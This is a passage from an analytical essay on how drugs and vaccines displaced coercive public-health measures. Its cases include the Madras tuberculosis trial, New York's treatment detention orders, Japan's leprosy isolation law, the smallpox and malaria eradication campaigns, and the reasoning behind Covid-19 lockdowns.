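The first row leaves out 30 patients, most of whom had resistant bacteria, had taken tuberculosis drugs before or had left treatment early. The relapse figures cover nearly all the patients whose disease was quiescent after a year. The last two rows include everyone except eight people who died of other causes.

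The sanatorium patients did better in the first year, by 13 percentage points, which is slightly more than chance would usually produce. Part of the gap comes from a strict definition of success. Seven home patients and three sanatorium patients were classed as doubtful because of one positive culture near the end of the year, and all ten were quiescent at five years. But thirteen home patients still had clearly active disease, compared with six sanatorium patients. Ten of those thirteen recovered by the fifth year, eight of them after taking reserve drugs. Menon wrote in 1966 that such drugs were too expensive and scarce for India to use on a large scale, so the five-year result probably overstates how well home treatment would have worked in an ordinary Indian clinic.

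The relapse rates are more reassuring, although with only eleven relapses, home treatment could have raised the rate by six or seven percentage points or lowered it by more. How long patients were treated seems to have mattered more than where. In the second year the Centre gave about half the quiescent patients isoniazid and the rest a placebo. Among those with no cavity left in the lung, none of the 42 on isoniazid relapsed, compared with seven of the 42 on the placebo. Patients who still had cavities got no such benefit.

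The case for home treatment also depended on whether it endangered patients' families. A companion study, *Prevalence of tuberculosis among close family contacts of tuberculous patients* (1960), followed relatives of both groups for the first year. The main danger to them had come before diagnosis, when the patient was untreated and infectious. After that, their risk was little different whether the patient stayed at home or went to a sanatorium. Children under seven were especially vulnerable.

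A five-year follow-up of the families also found no difference, and animal experiments support the same conclusion. Goswami and Reed's *Duration of Effective Tuberculosis Treatment, Not Acid-Fast Bacilli (AFB) Smear Status* cites work in Baltimore around 1960, in which guinea pigs breathed air from a tuberculosis ward. Treating the patients cut infections among the animals by 98%.

The Madras trial is unusually direct evidence of displacement. Both groups had the same drugs, so the trial measured what the sanatorium added, which was very little. No such comparison exists for penicillin and the American Plan. Menon knew of five other controlled trials, and none had found an advantage for sanatoriums over clinics or for rest over normal activity. He called the old virtues of the sanatorium "remarkably unimportant" for patients on adequate drugs.

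The trial shows that most patients no longer needed a sanatorium, but not why sanatoriums closed, and India had few to close. The Centre's first report, *A concurrent comparison of home and sanatorium treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1959), recorded 23,000 tuberculosis beds for about 2.5 million active cases, or one bed for every 109 patients. For most Indians the realistic alternative to drugs at home was no treatment. American sanatoriums closed gradually during the 1960s, and by the mid-1960s British doctors could nearly always cure the disease with drugs alone. This timing fits well with drugs having replaced sanatoriums, though better living conditions were also reducing the number of patients.

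The 1959 report recommended home treatment for most patients "provided an adequate service were established". Madras had such a service, with nurses, health visitors and social workers who kept patients in touch with the Centre for five years. But Menon warned that people who took their own pills for months often did so irregularly. The Centre therefore tried a regimen that patients took twice a week while staff watched. After a year, the disease was quiescent in 94% of these patients, compared with 85% of those who took daily pills at home. Menon thought twice-weekly supervision was practical for cities, but considered daily supervision impossible as a general policy.

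### New York: unfinished treatment and the return of detention

In the United States, governments cut tuberculosis services as the disease declined. Federal funding for tuberculosis ended in 1972, according to *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011*. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (1995), by Thomas Frieden and colleagues, reports that between 1978 and 1992 the number of patients in the city nearly tripled and the share with drug-resistant bacteria more than doubled.

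The cuts were only one cause of tuberculosis's return. Homelessness and crowding helped it spread, HIV weakened many people's resistance to it, and immigrants arrived from countries where it was common. Drugs could still cure most cases. *The U-shaped Curve of Concern*, an editorial from the time, reported that New York's rate of new cases had risen by 38% and called the return of such a treatable disease a paradox.

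Unfinished treatment helps to explain both the spread of tuberculosis and its resistance to drugs. A patient who stops early can relapse and infect others. A patient who takes the pills erratically may have only one effective drug in the body at a time, which undoes the advantage of a combination. Bacteria that resist this drug multiply, so the same combination contains one fewer effective drug when the patient next falls ill. Another interruption can lead to resistance to a second drug. The patient can then pass the resistant strain to someone who has never missed a dose.

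By the early 1990s, nearly 20% of New York's tuberculosis cases were multidrug-resistant, according to *Drug resistance reversal*. Missed doses did not cause all of these cases, because resistant bacteria also spread directly between people, and conditions in hospitals, shelters and jails made this easier.

The city rebuilt its programme around *directly observed therapy*, in which a health worker watches the patient take each dose. Between 1992 and 1994 enrolment grew from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300. The city also used rewards. *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries* describes payments worth $100 a month to patients with both tuberculosis and HIV who kept to their treatment, and $25 vouchers for people who continued treatment after leaving prison.

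Reported cases fell from 3,811 in 1992 to 895 in 2008, with a 21% fall by 1994. During that early decline, cases fell by more than 20% among homeless people, people with HIV and patients with multidrug-resistant disease, who had probably caught tuberculosis recently, but rose among elderly and foreign-born residents, whose illness usually came from an infection many years old. This is what one would expect if the city had interrupted the spread of the disease. Frieden and colleagues gave most of the credit to better completion of treatment and to observed therapy. That is plausible, but hospitals, shelters and jails were also improving their precautions, and the city had no comparison group to separate the effects.

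Health officials also began to use compulsion. TIME's *Forced Quarantine* reported that New York would confine the patients who most persistently abandoned treatment, and that Boston and Denver had adopted similar measures. Gasner, Maw and colleagues (1999), in *The use of legal action in New York City to ensure treatment*, reviewed the orders that the city's health commissioner issued between April 1993 and April 1995. Of more than 8,000 patients, 304 received one:

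- 150 had to take their drugs under observation.
- 139 had to stay in detention during treatment.
- 12 had to undergo an examination, and 3 had to complete treatment.

Infectious patients spent a median of three weeks in detention, while patients who were not infectious spent 28 weeks. The traditional purpose of isolation, preventing infection of others, cannot explain these longer detentions. The city held noninfectious patients so that they would finish their treatment and not relapse later, perhaps with a resistant strain. The drugs had removed the old reason for long isolation but created a new one, because there was now a cure for patients to complete.

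At least one court accepted this reasoning. A CDC summary of tuberculosis cases describes *City of New York v. Doe* (1994), in which a woman with multidrug-resistant disease argued that less restrictive treatment would protect the public. The judges found clear and convincing evidence that she could not keep to a course of treatment expected to last 18 to 24 months, and upheld her detention.

Excluding those who died or moved, 96% of the patients under orders completed treatment, but nobody knows how many would have done so without an order. The more useful finding is that the city seldom needed orders. It issued them to 17% of homeless patients, 29% of those who used crack cocaine and 38% of those who had been in prison or jail. Gasner and colleagues concluded that most patients, even those with severe social problems, would finish treatment without legal compulsion.

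*XDR-TB in South Africa* (Andrews, Basu and colleagues, 2007) quotes the New York City Tuberculosis Working Group, which called detention unethical unless officials first made a serious effort to fix services that made it almost impossible for patients to complete treatment. New York improved its services and detained patients in the same years, so its success does not show whether the detentions were necessary. But the small number of detention orders suggests that better services accounted for most of the success.

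### Isolation today

Isolation has become shorter for patients who do take their drugs, but more slowly than the evidence allowed. American programmes have most often isolated people for the first 14 days of treatment. Shah and colleagues trace this number to a 1976 commentary based on consensus, without specific evidence for two weeks. Many programmes also waited until no bacteria were visible in sputum under the microscope, which can take weeks or months, even though the bacteria still visible are often no longer viable.

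In 2024 the National Tuberculosis Coalition of America advised that most patients living in the community no longer need restrictions after five days of effective treatment. The advice allows longer isolation in some cases, such as when a patient may have drug-resistant disease or lives with small children. New York City adopted the five-day rule in March 2025. The city's announcement, *Updated Respiratory Isolation and Restrictions Recommendations* (Burzynski, 2025), cited the Madras trial, whose five-year results were published 59 years earlier.

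Delay harms patients. Before New York City changed its advice, Salerno, Squire and colleagues (2026) questioned 50 patients there for *A retrospective survey of patient experiences during hospital-based isolation for tuberculosis*. The patients had spent a median of 23 days in hospital isolation, and 37 had lost income. The survey took whoever was available at two clinics, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole city. The new rule does not change hospitals' own isolation policies, and the health department must still approve discharge plans for patients who may be infectious.

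Shorter isolation also depends on the services that New York had to rebuild. Goswami and Reed, who work on tuberculosis at the CDC, stress that programmes need rapid tests for drug resistance, careful review of each case and a way to check that patients are taking their drugs. A patient who interrupts treatment may become infectious again. Officials keep legal powers over such patients because tuberculosis control laws have stayed largely unchanged (Bonomo and Shah, 2025, *Rights-Based Legal Considerations for Tuberculosis Isolation Practices in Community Settings*).

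Funding for these services still tends to fall as cases fall. In 2011, when tuberculosis in Chicago had reached a historic low, the city considered closing its public clinics. The clinics did close, and their patients moved to private and charitable providers. Reported cases in the United States have since risen, from 7,882 in 2021 to more than 10,000 in 2024, the most in over a decade. This rise may differ from New York's epidemic. People born abroad accounted for 71% of the 2021 cases, and genetic tests linked only 12% of cases from 2020 and 2021 to recent transmission. But those figures predate most of the increase.

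### Japan's leprosy law

Leprosy, or Hansen's disease, comes from a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium and damages the skin and nerves. It does not spread easily, and most people are naturally immune. Many countries nevertheless isolated patients, often for life. Japan kept its isolation law until 1996, about half a century after effective treatment appeared.

Japan's first leprosy law, in 1907, targeted homeless patients. A 1931 law extended compulsory isolation to patients living at home, and local officials and police helped find them. Sanatorium directors could punish residents without trial, and doctors sterilised many men as a condition of marriage. In the early 1940s doctors in Louisiana discovered that a drug called promin could treat the disease, and Japanese patients began to receive it later in the decade.

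When Japan's parliament revised the leprosy law in 1953, it kept compulsory isolation, despite hunger strikes and sit-ins by patients against the bill. The new law made it an offence to leave a sanatorium without permission and contained no procedure for release, although sanatoriums did discharge some people. In 1958 an international congress in Tokyo called for an end to special leprosy laws. Hawaii, which had sent patients to a remote peninsula for a century, ended compulsory isolation in 1969, but Japan's law remained in force until 1996.

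Sanatorium directors did much to keep compulsory isolation in place. In 1951 three of them told parliament that they needed stronger powers to bring patients in. The most influential, Kensuke Mitsuda, had spent his career building the system, and legislators relied on such men for medical advice. Patients had far less influence, and many families had broken off contact with them out of fear of the disease.

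Over time the system also made its residents dependent on it. Few clinics outside the sanatoriums treated leprosy, and ordinary health insurance did not cover the drugs. Many residents had grown old with disabilities and had no home to return to. They feared that repeal would end the state's duty to house and care for them, so even the patients' association hesitated to demand it. New cases were becoming rare, so few other people had a reason to press for change. Officials also found it easier to relax the rules quietly than to repeal them.

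Governments faced much more pressure to end isolation for tuberculosis than for leprosy. There were far more tuberculosis patients, beds were expensive or scarce, and clinics could treat people at home. A health service saved money by closing its tuberculosis sanatoriums, whereas Japan would have had to build an alternative for its leprosy patients before it could close their institutions.

Repeal became possible when its supporters separated ending isolation from ending care. In 1994 Fujio Otani, a former senior health official, proposed ending the law while guaranteeing support for people already in sanatoriums. The next year, Japan's society of leprosy specialists admitted its share of responsibility. Parliament repealed the law in 1996, with a promise that residents could stay and keep receiving care.

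Former patients then sued the government, and in May 2001 the Kumamoto District Court ruled in their favour. It held that the isolation provisions had become plainly unconstitutional by 1960 at the latest, partly because effective drugs existed and the disease was hard to catch. The drugs had therefore given patients a strong legal argument against isolation some forty years before a court ruled on it. The government decided not to appeal and compensated patients across the country. By then most remaining sanatorium residents were over seventy, and few moved out.

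## Smallpox and malaria: two eradication campaigns with opposite results

Drugs let a country close its tuberculosis sanatoriums whatever its neighbours did. But a country that had got rid of smallpox had to keep vaccinating, because travellers could bring the disease back. Such a programme can end safely only after *eradication*, the reduction of a disease to zero cases worldwide. (*Elimination* means ending transmission in one country or region.) The World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate malaria in 1955 and smallpox in 1959, each time relying on a cheap and powerful technology. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, and routine vaccination against it then ended everywhere. WHO gave up on the rapid eradication of malaria in 1969, and the world still had about 282 million cases in 2024.

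### A vaccine that needed compulsion

Smallpox killed up to a third of the people it infected and scarred many survivors. In 1796 Edward Jenner showed that cowpox, a much milder infection, protected people against it. The resulting vaccine fits Weinberg's idea of a fix well, since one short procedure protects for years. But somebody still had to bring each child to a vaccinator, and many British parents did not.

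*Patterns of smallpox mortality in London, England, over three centuries* sets out the main laws as Parliament moved towards compulsory vaccination. An 1840 Act made vaccination free, an 1853 Act required it for every child in the first four months of life, and an 1867 Act introduced penalties for parents who disobeyed. Unlike penicillin, which arrived when a coercive programme already existed, the smallpox vaccine led to a new one.

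Leicester became a centre of resistance, and opponents there formed an Anti-Vaccination League in 1869. *Leicester and the Anti-Vaccination Movement, 1853-1889* (Ross, 1967) describes how local officials moved from printed warnings to prosecutions, and how some parents went to prison. Hansard records that in February 1885 an MP asked the government about more than four thousand Leicester parents who faced prosecution. A demonstration in Leicester that year drew delegates from over fifty other leagues. *Leicester’s Anti-Vaccination League* (Wessel, 2020) notes that several councillors softened their views because they feared losing their seats.

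The opponents' alternative became known as the Leicester method. The University of Leicester's *Smallpox in Leicester* (2015) explains that officials moved each new patient to an isolation hospital and quarantined the patient's family and other contacts. The method relied on vaccination more than its supporters liked to admit. The physician James Glover reported in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) that the city revaccinated its medical officer, inspectors and nurses, along with everyone else in a patient's house.

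The results were respectable. *Progress in Medicine*, a medical digest of the period, reports that one of 178 vaccinated patients in Leicester died, compared with 19 of 153 unvaccinated patients. Age may explain part of the difference, since the unvaccinated were probably younger. Gloucester, a smaller city that had also neglected vaccination, did much worse. *An Object Lesson for Antivaccinists* reports 1,300 cases among the city's 42,000 people in the first three and a half months of 1896. Isolation could also fail when an outbreak grew. According to *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* (Stephens, 1904), a royal commission warned that no town could know in advance how many hospital beds it would need.

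England weakened compulsory vaccination for political reasons while smallpox was still present. From 1898 parents could claim a conscientious objection, and officials had issued over 200,000 exemption certificates by the end of that year. After Parliament made exemption easier in 1907, the share of newborns with an exemption rose to a quarter. Britain dropped the legal requirement in 1948. Similar arguments about compulsion returned with Covid-19 vaccine mandates.

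### How the smallpox campaign worked

Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed global smallpox eradication to WHO's annual assembly in 1958. Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988) describe his reasoning in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, part of WHO's official history. The Soviet Union had stopped transmission in 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but it recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because people kept bringing the virus from Afghanistan and Iran. As long as any country had smallpox, every other country had to keep paying to vaccinate its people.

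Eradication was therefore a weakest-link problem, because no country could stop vaccinating until the last one had stopped transmission. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of what malaria programmes could learn from smallpox, cites the phrase "ping-pong smallpox" for infections that bounced back and forth between countries. Richer countries thus had a selfish reason to help poorer ones. The assembly's 1958 resolution presented vaccination as a temporary measure, stating that eradication might make it redundant and would cost less than the world already spent on controlling smallpox.

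In 1959 WHO adopted a plan to vaccinate 80% of people in affected countries within four to five years, at about ten cents per person. Zhdanov had suggested adding the Leicester method, but the resolutions left it out. Money was short and progress uneven, so WHO began an intensified programme in 1967. *Smallpox eradication* gives an estimate of 10 to 15 million cases in 44 countries for that year.

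Better tools helped. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, which ruined the liquid kind. The *bifurcated needle*, which holds a drop of vaccine between two prongs, used only a quarter as much vaccine as earlier methods, and nearly every vaccination with it worked. By September 1973, mass vaccination and simple efforts to contain outbreaks had stopped transmission in all but five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

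In India smallpox persisted even though most people were immune. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a later chapter of the official history, gives three reasons. The population was dense, health staff often suppressed reports of cases, and travellers carried the virus a long way. In 1974 and 1975, 18% of outbreaks with a known source had started in another state. More vaccination of the general population would have done little about any of these. WHO and Indian staff instead developed a much stricter version of what Leicester had done:

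1. Health workers visited every village, and later every house, with a picture of a smallpox patient. Each national search in India took more than 120,000 people.
2. Officials paid for reports of cases. India's reward rose from 50 rupees in early 1974 to 1,000 in July 1975, when some workers earned 10 rupees a day or less.
3. A team isolated the patient, usually at home, and listed all the residents of the village by name before vaccinating them. Listing people first made it harder for anyone to hide.
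4. Other teams searched and vaccinated house by house for 8 to 10 kilometres around.
5. A vaccinator stayed in the village until 28 days, and later 42 days, had passed since the last patient fell ill.

Smallpox suited this approach because the rash was easy to recognise, people rarely spread the virus before they felt ill, and the vaccine could protect someone already exposed if given within a few days. A team that arrived early could therefore contain an outbreak by vaccinating a few thousand people.

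Success also depended on how well staff did the work, and at first much of it was done poorly. After India's first search, supervisors reported that staff had visited 90% of villages, but independent teams found that they had covered fewer than half. Even so, the search uncovered more than 10,000 cases. Inspectors then revisited a sample of places after every search, and staff repeated the whole search wherever coverage fell below 85%. In 1974, between 25% and 30% of Indian outbreaks were still producing cases more than 20 days after containment began, compared with only 5% in 1975. The vaccine had not changed between those years, so better organisation explains most of the improvement.

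Containment brought back compulsion. Teams hired four guards for each infected house and nailed shut every door but one. Some staff went further. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* reports research by historian Paul Greenough, who found heavy-handed methods in India and Bangladesh. In Bihar in 1975, for example, health officials arrived at a tribal person's house with police. Greenough's 1995 study covers 1973 to 1975, when American epidemiologists working for WHO intimidated local health officials and used coercion to contain outbreaks. He accepted that coercion worked in the short run but thought resentment of it may have made people warier of later vaccination campaigns.

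Nepali Times adds that coerced vaccination was not common, and Cohen found that the programme generally discouraged it because it provoked opposition. It is hard to judge whether the campaign needed force at the end. One household that refused vaccination could keep an outbreak going, a village-scale version of the weakest-link problem. But payment and persuasion achieved a great deal. In Somalia in 1977, the public reported 48% of the outbreaks, more than house-to-house searches found. Ethiopian and Somali patients with a mild form of the disease accepted isolation more readily when they received new clothes on recovery.

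The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, an unvaccinated hospital cook in Somalia. He survived and later worked as a polio vaccinator. WHO kept searching for further cases, offered $1,000 for any report it could confirm, and declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Fenner and colleagues estimate that international assistance from 1967 to 1979 came to about $98 million, roughly twice the original forecast. The programme was short of money even in 1976, when the only known cases were in Ethiopia.

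Some governments stopped routine vaccination before smallpox was eradicated. The United States did so in 1972, because the vaccine's rare but serious side effects had become a bigger danger there than imported smallpox. After 1980 the remaining countries could stop too, and travellers no longer needed vaccination certificates. Two laboratories still hold the virus and some governments keep vaccine in reserve, but no country has had to bring back routine vaccination of the public. In this case a technology did replace a coercive programme, but only after a worldwide programme of searching, isolation and vaccination had eradicated the disease.

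### How much transmission a campaign must block

A short calculation shows why malaria was so much harder. The *basic reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody has protection. If a campaign blocks a share *b* of transmission, each case causes R × (1 − b) new ones. The disease dies out when this is below 1:

R × (1 − b) < 1, so b > 1 − 1/R

The share a measure blocks is roughly its effectiveness times its coverage, as in the formula for remaining harm. The last column of this table shows how many people a 95% effective measure would have to reach.

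| R | Transmission to block | Coverage needed at 95% effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 80% | More than 84% |
| 10 | More than 90% | More than 95% |
| 100 | More than 99% | Impossible |
| 3,000 | More than 99.97% | Impossible |

Estimates of R for smallpox are mostly around 5, which fits WHO's original target of 80%. But smallpox could survive in a country that had met this target if immunity was uneven. In a district where only 40% of people were immune, each case would still cause 5 × 0.6 = 3 more.

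*Revisiting the Basic Reproductive Number for Malaria* (Smith, McKenzie and colleagues, 2007) estimated R in 121 African populations and found values from about 1 to more than 3,000. The highest values should be treated with some caution, because the standard formulas overstate how many people one case can infect in a small population. But even an R of 100 is too high for a measure that is 95% effective to end transmission, even if it reaches everyone, so a campaign would have to combine several measures and keep them all working.

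Malaria's R can be so high because mosquitoes carry the parasite between people. One person may stay infectious for months and infect many mosquitoes, each of which may bite several people. Smallpox passed only between humans, so a campaign that protected humans protected every possible host. When a country eliminates malaria, the mosquitoes usually remain, and one infected traveller can restart transmission.

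An animal that can keep an infection going without humans is an even greater obstacle. Yellow fever circulates among monkeys, so it would survive even if no person had it. The main human malaria parasites have no important animal host except the mosquito, which lives only for weeks. Eradicating malaria was therefore possible in principle.

### How DDT was meant to end malaria

Many malaria mosquitoes rest on an indoor wall after biting. In the 1930s, health workers sprayed walls with pyrethrum, an insecticide made from flowers, but had to respray them every week. DDT, which the US Army first used against malaria during the Second World War, needed spraying only once or twice a year. That made it practical to protect large rural areas.

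Spraying could work without killing every mosquito. After a mosquito bites an infected person, the parasite takes about ten days to develop before it can infect anyone else. If 90% of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35% live for ten days. If spraying cuts daily survival to 60%, only about 0.6% do. Shortening mosquitoes' lives can therefore almost stop transmission, whereas halving their number would only halve it. In the 1950s the malariologist George Macdonald set out this advantage in a mathematical model, which became part of the scientific case for eradication.

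Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, describe urgency as the other part of the case for eradication. Mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT by 1951, and supporters of eradication argued that the world should use its most effective tool, DDT, before it stopped working. Experience in Greece also suggested that malaria need not return if spraying stopped after a few years without transmission.

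WHO's experts therefore designed a campaign with a time limit. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) describes its four phases. The first was about a year of preparation. In the second, called "attack", teams sprayed every house in malarious areas. Once transmission had stopped, the "consolidation" phase began, in which spraying ended and staff looked for any remaining cases. After three years without a local case, the ordinary health service took over and watched for new cases until the rest of the world had eliminated malaria.

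The malaria campaign's planners assumed that scientists already knew everything they needed to know. Countries had to follow standard instructions to receive international money. Most gave up older measures, such as draining marshes and preventing bites, and at first the planners considered even malaria drugs unnecessary. WHO preferred to train new staff because experienced malariologists kept adapting the plan to local conditions. Research funding shrank because there seemed little point in studying a disease that was expected to disappear soon.

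Nobody knew how to stop malaria transmission in tropical Africa, as critics pointed out in 1955. According to *The Global Health System*, the eradication campaign left out much of the region from the start. The campaign therefore could not have eradicated malaria even if it had succeeded everywhere else.

### Sri Lanka's return to malaria

Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, was a model for the malaria campaign. It began spraying DDT in 1945 and joined the eradication programme in 1958. Reported cases fell from 91,990 in 1953 to 17 in 1963, and only six of those 17 people had caught the disease on the island. In April 1963 the government stopped spraying except around jungle areas.

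New cases appeared within months. Teams resumed spraying in the affected places, but malaria kept spreading. *Epochal changes in the association between malaria epidemics and El Niño* gives 537,700 registered cases for 1969. The true number of infections was probably higher. *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate of 1.5 million cases for 1967 and 1968 together.

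DDT resistance, which people often blame for this, cannot explain why malaria began to return in places that had stopped using DDT. *Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria* repeats the belief that resistance contributed "in a big way" to the epidemic of 1967–68, but the Anti-Malaria Campaign first detected possible resistance in 1969, when the epidemic was well under way. Some mosquitoes may have been resistant earlier without anyone noticing, and Karunaweera and colleagues point out that no specimens survive to settle the matter. Resistance does help to explain why the country could not bring malaria back down to its earlier level. By 1974 all the island's malaria mosquitoes showed resistance, and in 1977 the government switched to another insecticide, malathion.

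The early end of spraying and the failure of surveillance explain the start of the epidemic better. In 1954, Sri Lanka had cut spraying, seen cases rise and quickly sent the teams back. But Nájera and colleagues report that in the 1960s the surveillance system failed to react to four years of clear deterioration and did not use thirty years of knowledge about when epidemics tended to occur. Low rainfall made things worse by turning rivers in the wet part of the island into pools where mosquitoes could breed.

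Funding also fell. The United States, which had supplied more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963, the year Sri Lanka recorded 17 cases. WHO could then offer much less technical help. In 1969 its assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should return to controlling it.

### Why malaria returned elsewhere

Sri Lanka's experience was fairly typical. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Malaria resurgence*, searched the literature for places where control had reduced malaria and the disease had then increased again. They found 75 such events in 61 countries and recorded every cause that anyone had suggested:

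| Suggested cause | Events (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 (91%) |
| Conditions more favourable to malaria, such as migration or weather | 44 (59%) |
| Resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 (32%) |

The categories overlap, and only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with detailed analysis. The pattern among those 45 was similar, with 27 involving weaker programmes and three involving technical problems such as resistance. The method may also understate resistance because it counts only places where control worked at first, so it misses any where mosquitoes avoided or survived the insecticide from the beginning.

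Malaria control depended heavily on continued funding. The United States provided the DDT for India's campaign, and malaria fell from an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. When American support ended, India could not buy or make enough DDT. Its supply was more than 30% short in 1965–66, and the country had 6 million malaria cases in 1976. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying with another insecticide cut the share of people infected to 2% or less. Spraying stopped after the local government became responsible for the cost, which equalled the district's entire health budget.

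Some donors left because the campaign had gone well. Thailand lost its outside funding after the share of blood tests positive for malaria had fallen to 1.7%, and within six years the figure was 8%. These donors wrongly treated a low number of cases as proof that the danger had gone. Spraying reduces transmission but usually leaves R, the potential for transmission, unchanged, so malaria tends to return to its old level when spraying stops. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes a trial at Garki in northern Nigeria, where spraying and preventive drugs greatly reduced malaria despite intense transmission. After the trial ended, malaria quickly returned to its original level.

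Weak health services made this worse. A country in the consolidation phase had to find its last few cases, which required clinics, laboratories and staff in remote areas. Many countries lacked these, and their spraying organisations were separate from whatever health service existed. Most of the countries that WHO had certified free of malaria by 2010 either had a long history of control, such as Italy, Spain and the United States, or were islands with tourist economies.

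Malaria has not returned to many of these countries. *A sticky situation* calls this stability unexpected. Economic development probably lowered R in some of them, for example through better housing, and good health services treated imported cases before they could spread. Countries could then safely scale back spraying. DDT contributed to elimination, but something else had to keep malaria out after spraying stopped.

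The smallpox programme learned from these failures. Its planners gave countries principles to adapt, not detailed orders, and paid for research throughout. They also judged progress by counting outbreaks, which was more useful than counting vaccinations. But better management alone would not have eradicated malaria. Donald Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign, did not think anyone could repeat its success against malaria with the tools then available.

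Sri Lanka eventually eliminated malaria within its borders. It combined prompt treatment, bed nets, selective spraying and careful surveillance, and kept them going through a civil war. It recorded no local cases in 2013, and WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016. It still has to watch for cases among travellers.

### Malaria in 2025 and 2026

The latest worldwide estimate, reported in allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026), is 282 million malaria cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before. Africa had 94% of the cases and 95% of the deaths. WHO blames climate change, biological resistance, shrinking donor funding and measures that reach too few people, most of which would have been familiar problems in the 1960s.

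Funding has become less secure since then. The Global Fund, one of the main international funders of malaria programmes, describes "abrupt and far-reaching cuts" in international health financing during 2025 in its *Results Report 2026* (2026). In southern Africa, cases have increased over the past two years and several countries have lost ground, according to allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets* (2026). Rwanda's recent experience resembles the older resurgences. *Investigating the resurgence of malaria in Rwanda* reports that cases fell from 4.8 million in 2016/17 to 620,000 seven years later, then rose to about 800,000 in 2024. It links the rise to resistance, funding and climate, among other causes.

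Some places are doing much better. Burkina Faso, one of the ten countries with the most malaria, reported 32% fewer cases and 44% fewer deaths in 2025 than in 2024 (allAfrica, *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden*, 2026). It still had about 7.3 million cases.

WHO recommended the first malaria vaccine for children in 2021 and a second, R21, in 2023. At the trial sites with seasonal malaria, R21 prevented about three-quarters of cases in the first year. Even if it blocked transmission equally well and everyone received it, it would end malaria only where R is below 4. In practice, health services give the vaccines to young children, but older children and adults also carry the parasite, and protection fades without a booster. The vaccines can save many lives, but countries still need nets, spraying, drugs and people to deliver them.

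## Covid-19 vaccines and the end of lockdowns

The smallpox and malaria campaigns started with a technology that already worked. When Covid-19 spread around the world in early 2020, governments had neither a vaccine nor a proven drug. They closed schools and workplaces, banned gatherings and ordered people to stay at home. These lockdowns were a holding measure on a scale nobody had tried before. Vaccines then arrived sooner than many experts expected, and by 2022 nearly every country had lifted its lockdown.

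### The plan to wait for a vaccine

In March 2020, Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), better known as Report 9. It compared two strategies for Britain and the United States. *Mitigation* would slow the epidemic and protect the people most at risk, while others gradually became immune through infection. *Suppression* would reduce the number of new infections per case to below 1 and keep it there. The table gives the predictions for Great Britain, assuming that each case would cause 2.4 more without either strategy.

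| Strategy | Predicted deaths | Duration of general social distancing |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | None |
| Best mitigation plan | About 250,000 | None, but over-70s keep apart for four months |
| Suppression with all the measures considered | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | 71% to 78% of the time |

Even the best mitigation plan would have needed at least eight times as many critical care beds as hospitals could provide, so Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. But suppression would leave most people without immunity, so the epidemic would return if governments lifted the restrictions. The better suppression had worked, the larger the new epidemic would be. The restrictions would have to continue, at least on and off, until a vaccine was available, "potentially 18 months or more". Ferguson and colleagues warned that the first vaccines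 might not work well and that suppression might not last. They did not try to weigh the social and economic harm suppression would cause.

Mitigation would have saved lives even without a vaccine, but suppression mostly postponed deaths that a vaccine was then needed to prevent.

### When a holding measure is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows what a government is betting on when it adopts a holding measure. The measure is worth its cost if

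p × B > c × T

Here p is the chance that the technology arrives, B is the harm that waiting permanently prevents if it does, c is the monthly cost of the measure, and T is the number of months the measure is likely to last. As an invented example, suppose B is 100 and c is 4. If the technology is 90% likely to arrive, waiting is worthwhile for up to 22.5 months. If it is only 50% likely, the limit falls to 12.5 months. The limit is also 12.5 months if the technology is certain to arrive but prevents only half the harm. T has to include the months spent waiting if the technology never arrives, so a government also needs some idea of when it would give up.

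The harm from each month of lockdown is unlikely to stay constant. Hale (2023), in *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry*, reviews evidence that long restrictions harmed mental health, increased domestic violence and set back children's learning. Dutch primary pupils fell behind after only eight weeks of school closure. People also complied less as the pandemic went on, especially in countries where they had little trust in one another, so a later month of lockdown could do more harm and achieve less than an earlier one. Some of the harm would have occurred without any law, because frightened people stay at home anyway, so only the additional harm counts against lockdown.

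Waiting can also have benefits that do not depend on the hoped-for technology. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest Covid-19 patients. People who caught the virus after that had a better chance of survival than those who caught it in March. Hale adds that governments with good systems for testing people and tracing their contacts could rely less on severe restrictions, which lowers c. But vaccine trials need infections to show whether a vaccine works, so very successful suppression can delay the vaccine that would allow restrictions to end.

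The inequality includes only the remaining wait, not the months already spent waiting, since no decision can recover those. In November 2020, the first large trials showed that vaccines worked very well. The chance of success rose almost to certainty, and the remaining wait shrank to a few months for the people most at risk. An infection postponed until spring could now be prevented altogether. The trial results therefore strengthened the case for restrictions that winter, and vaccination later weakened it.

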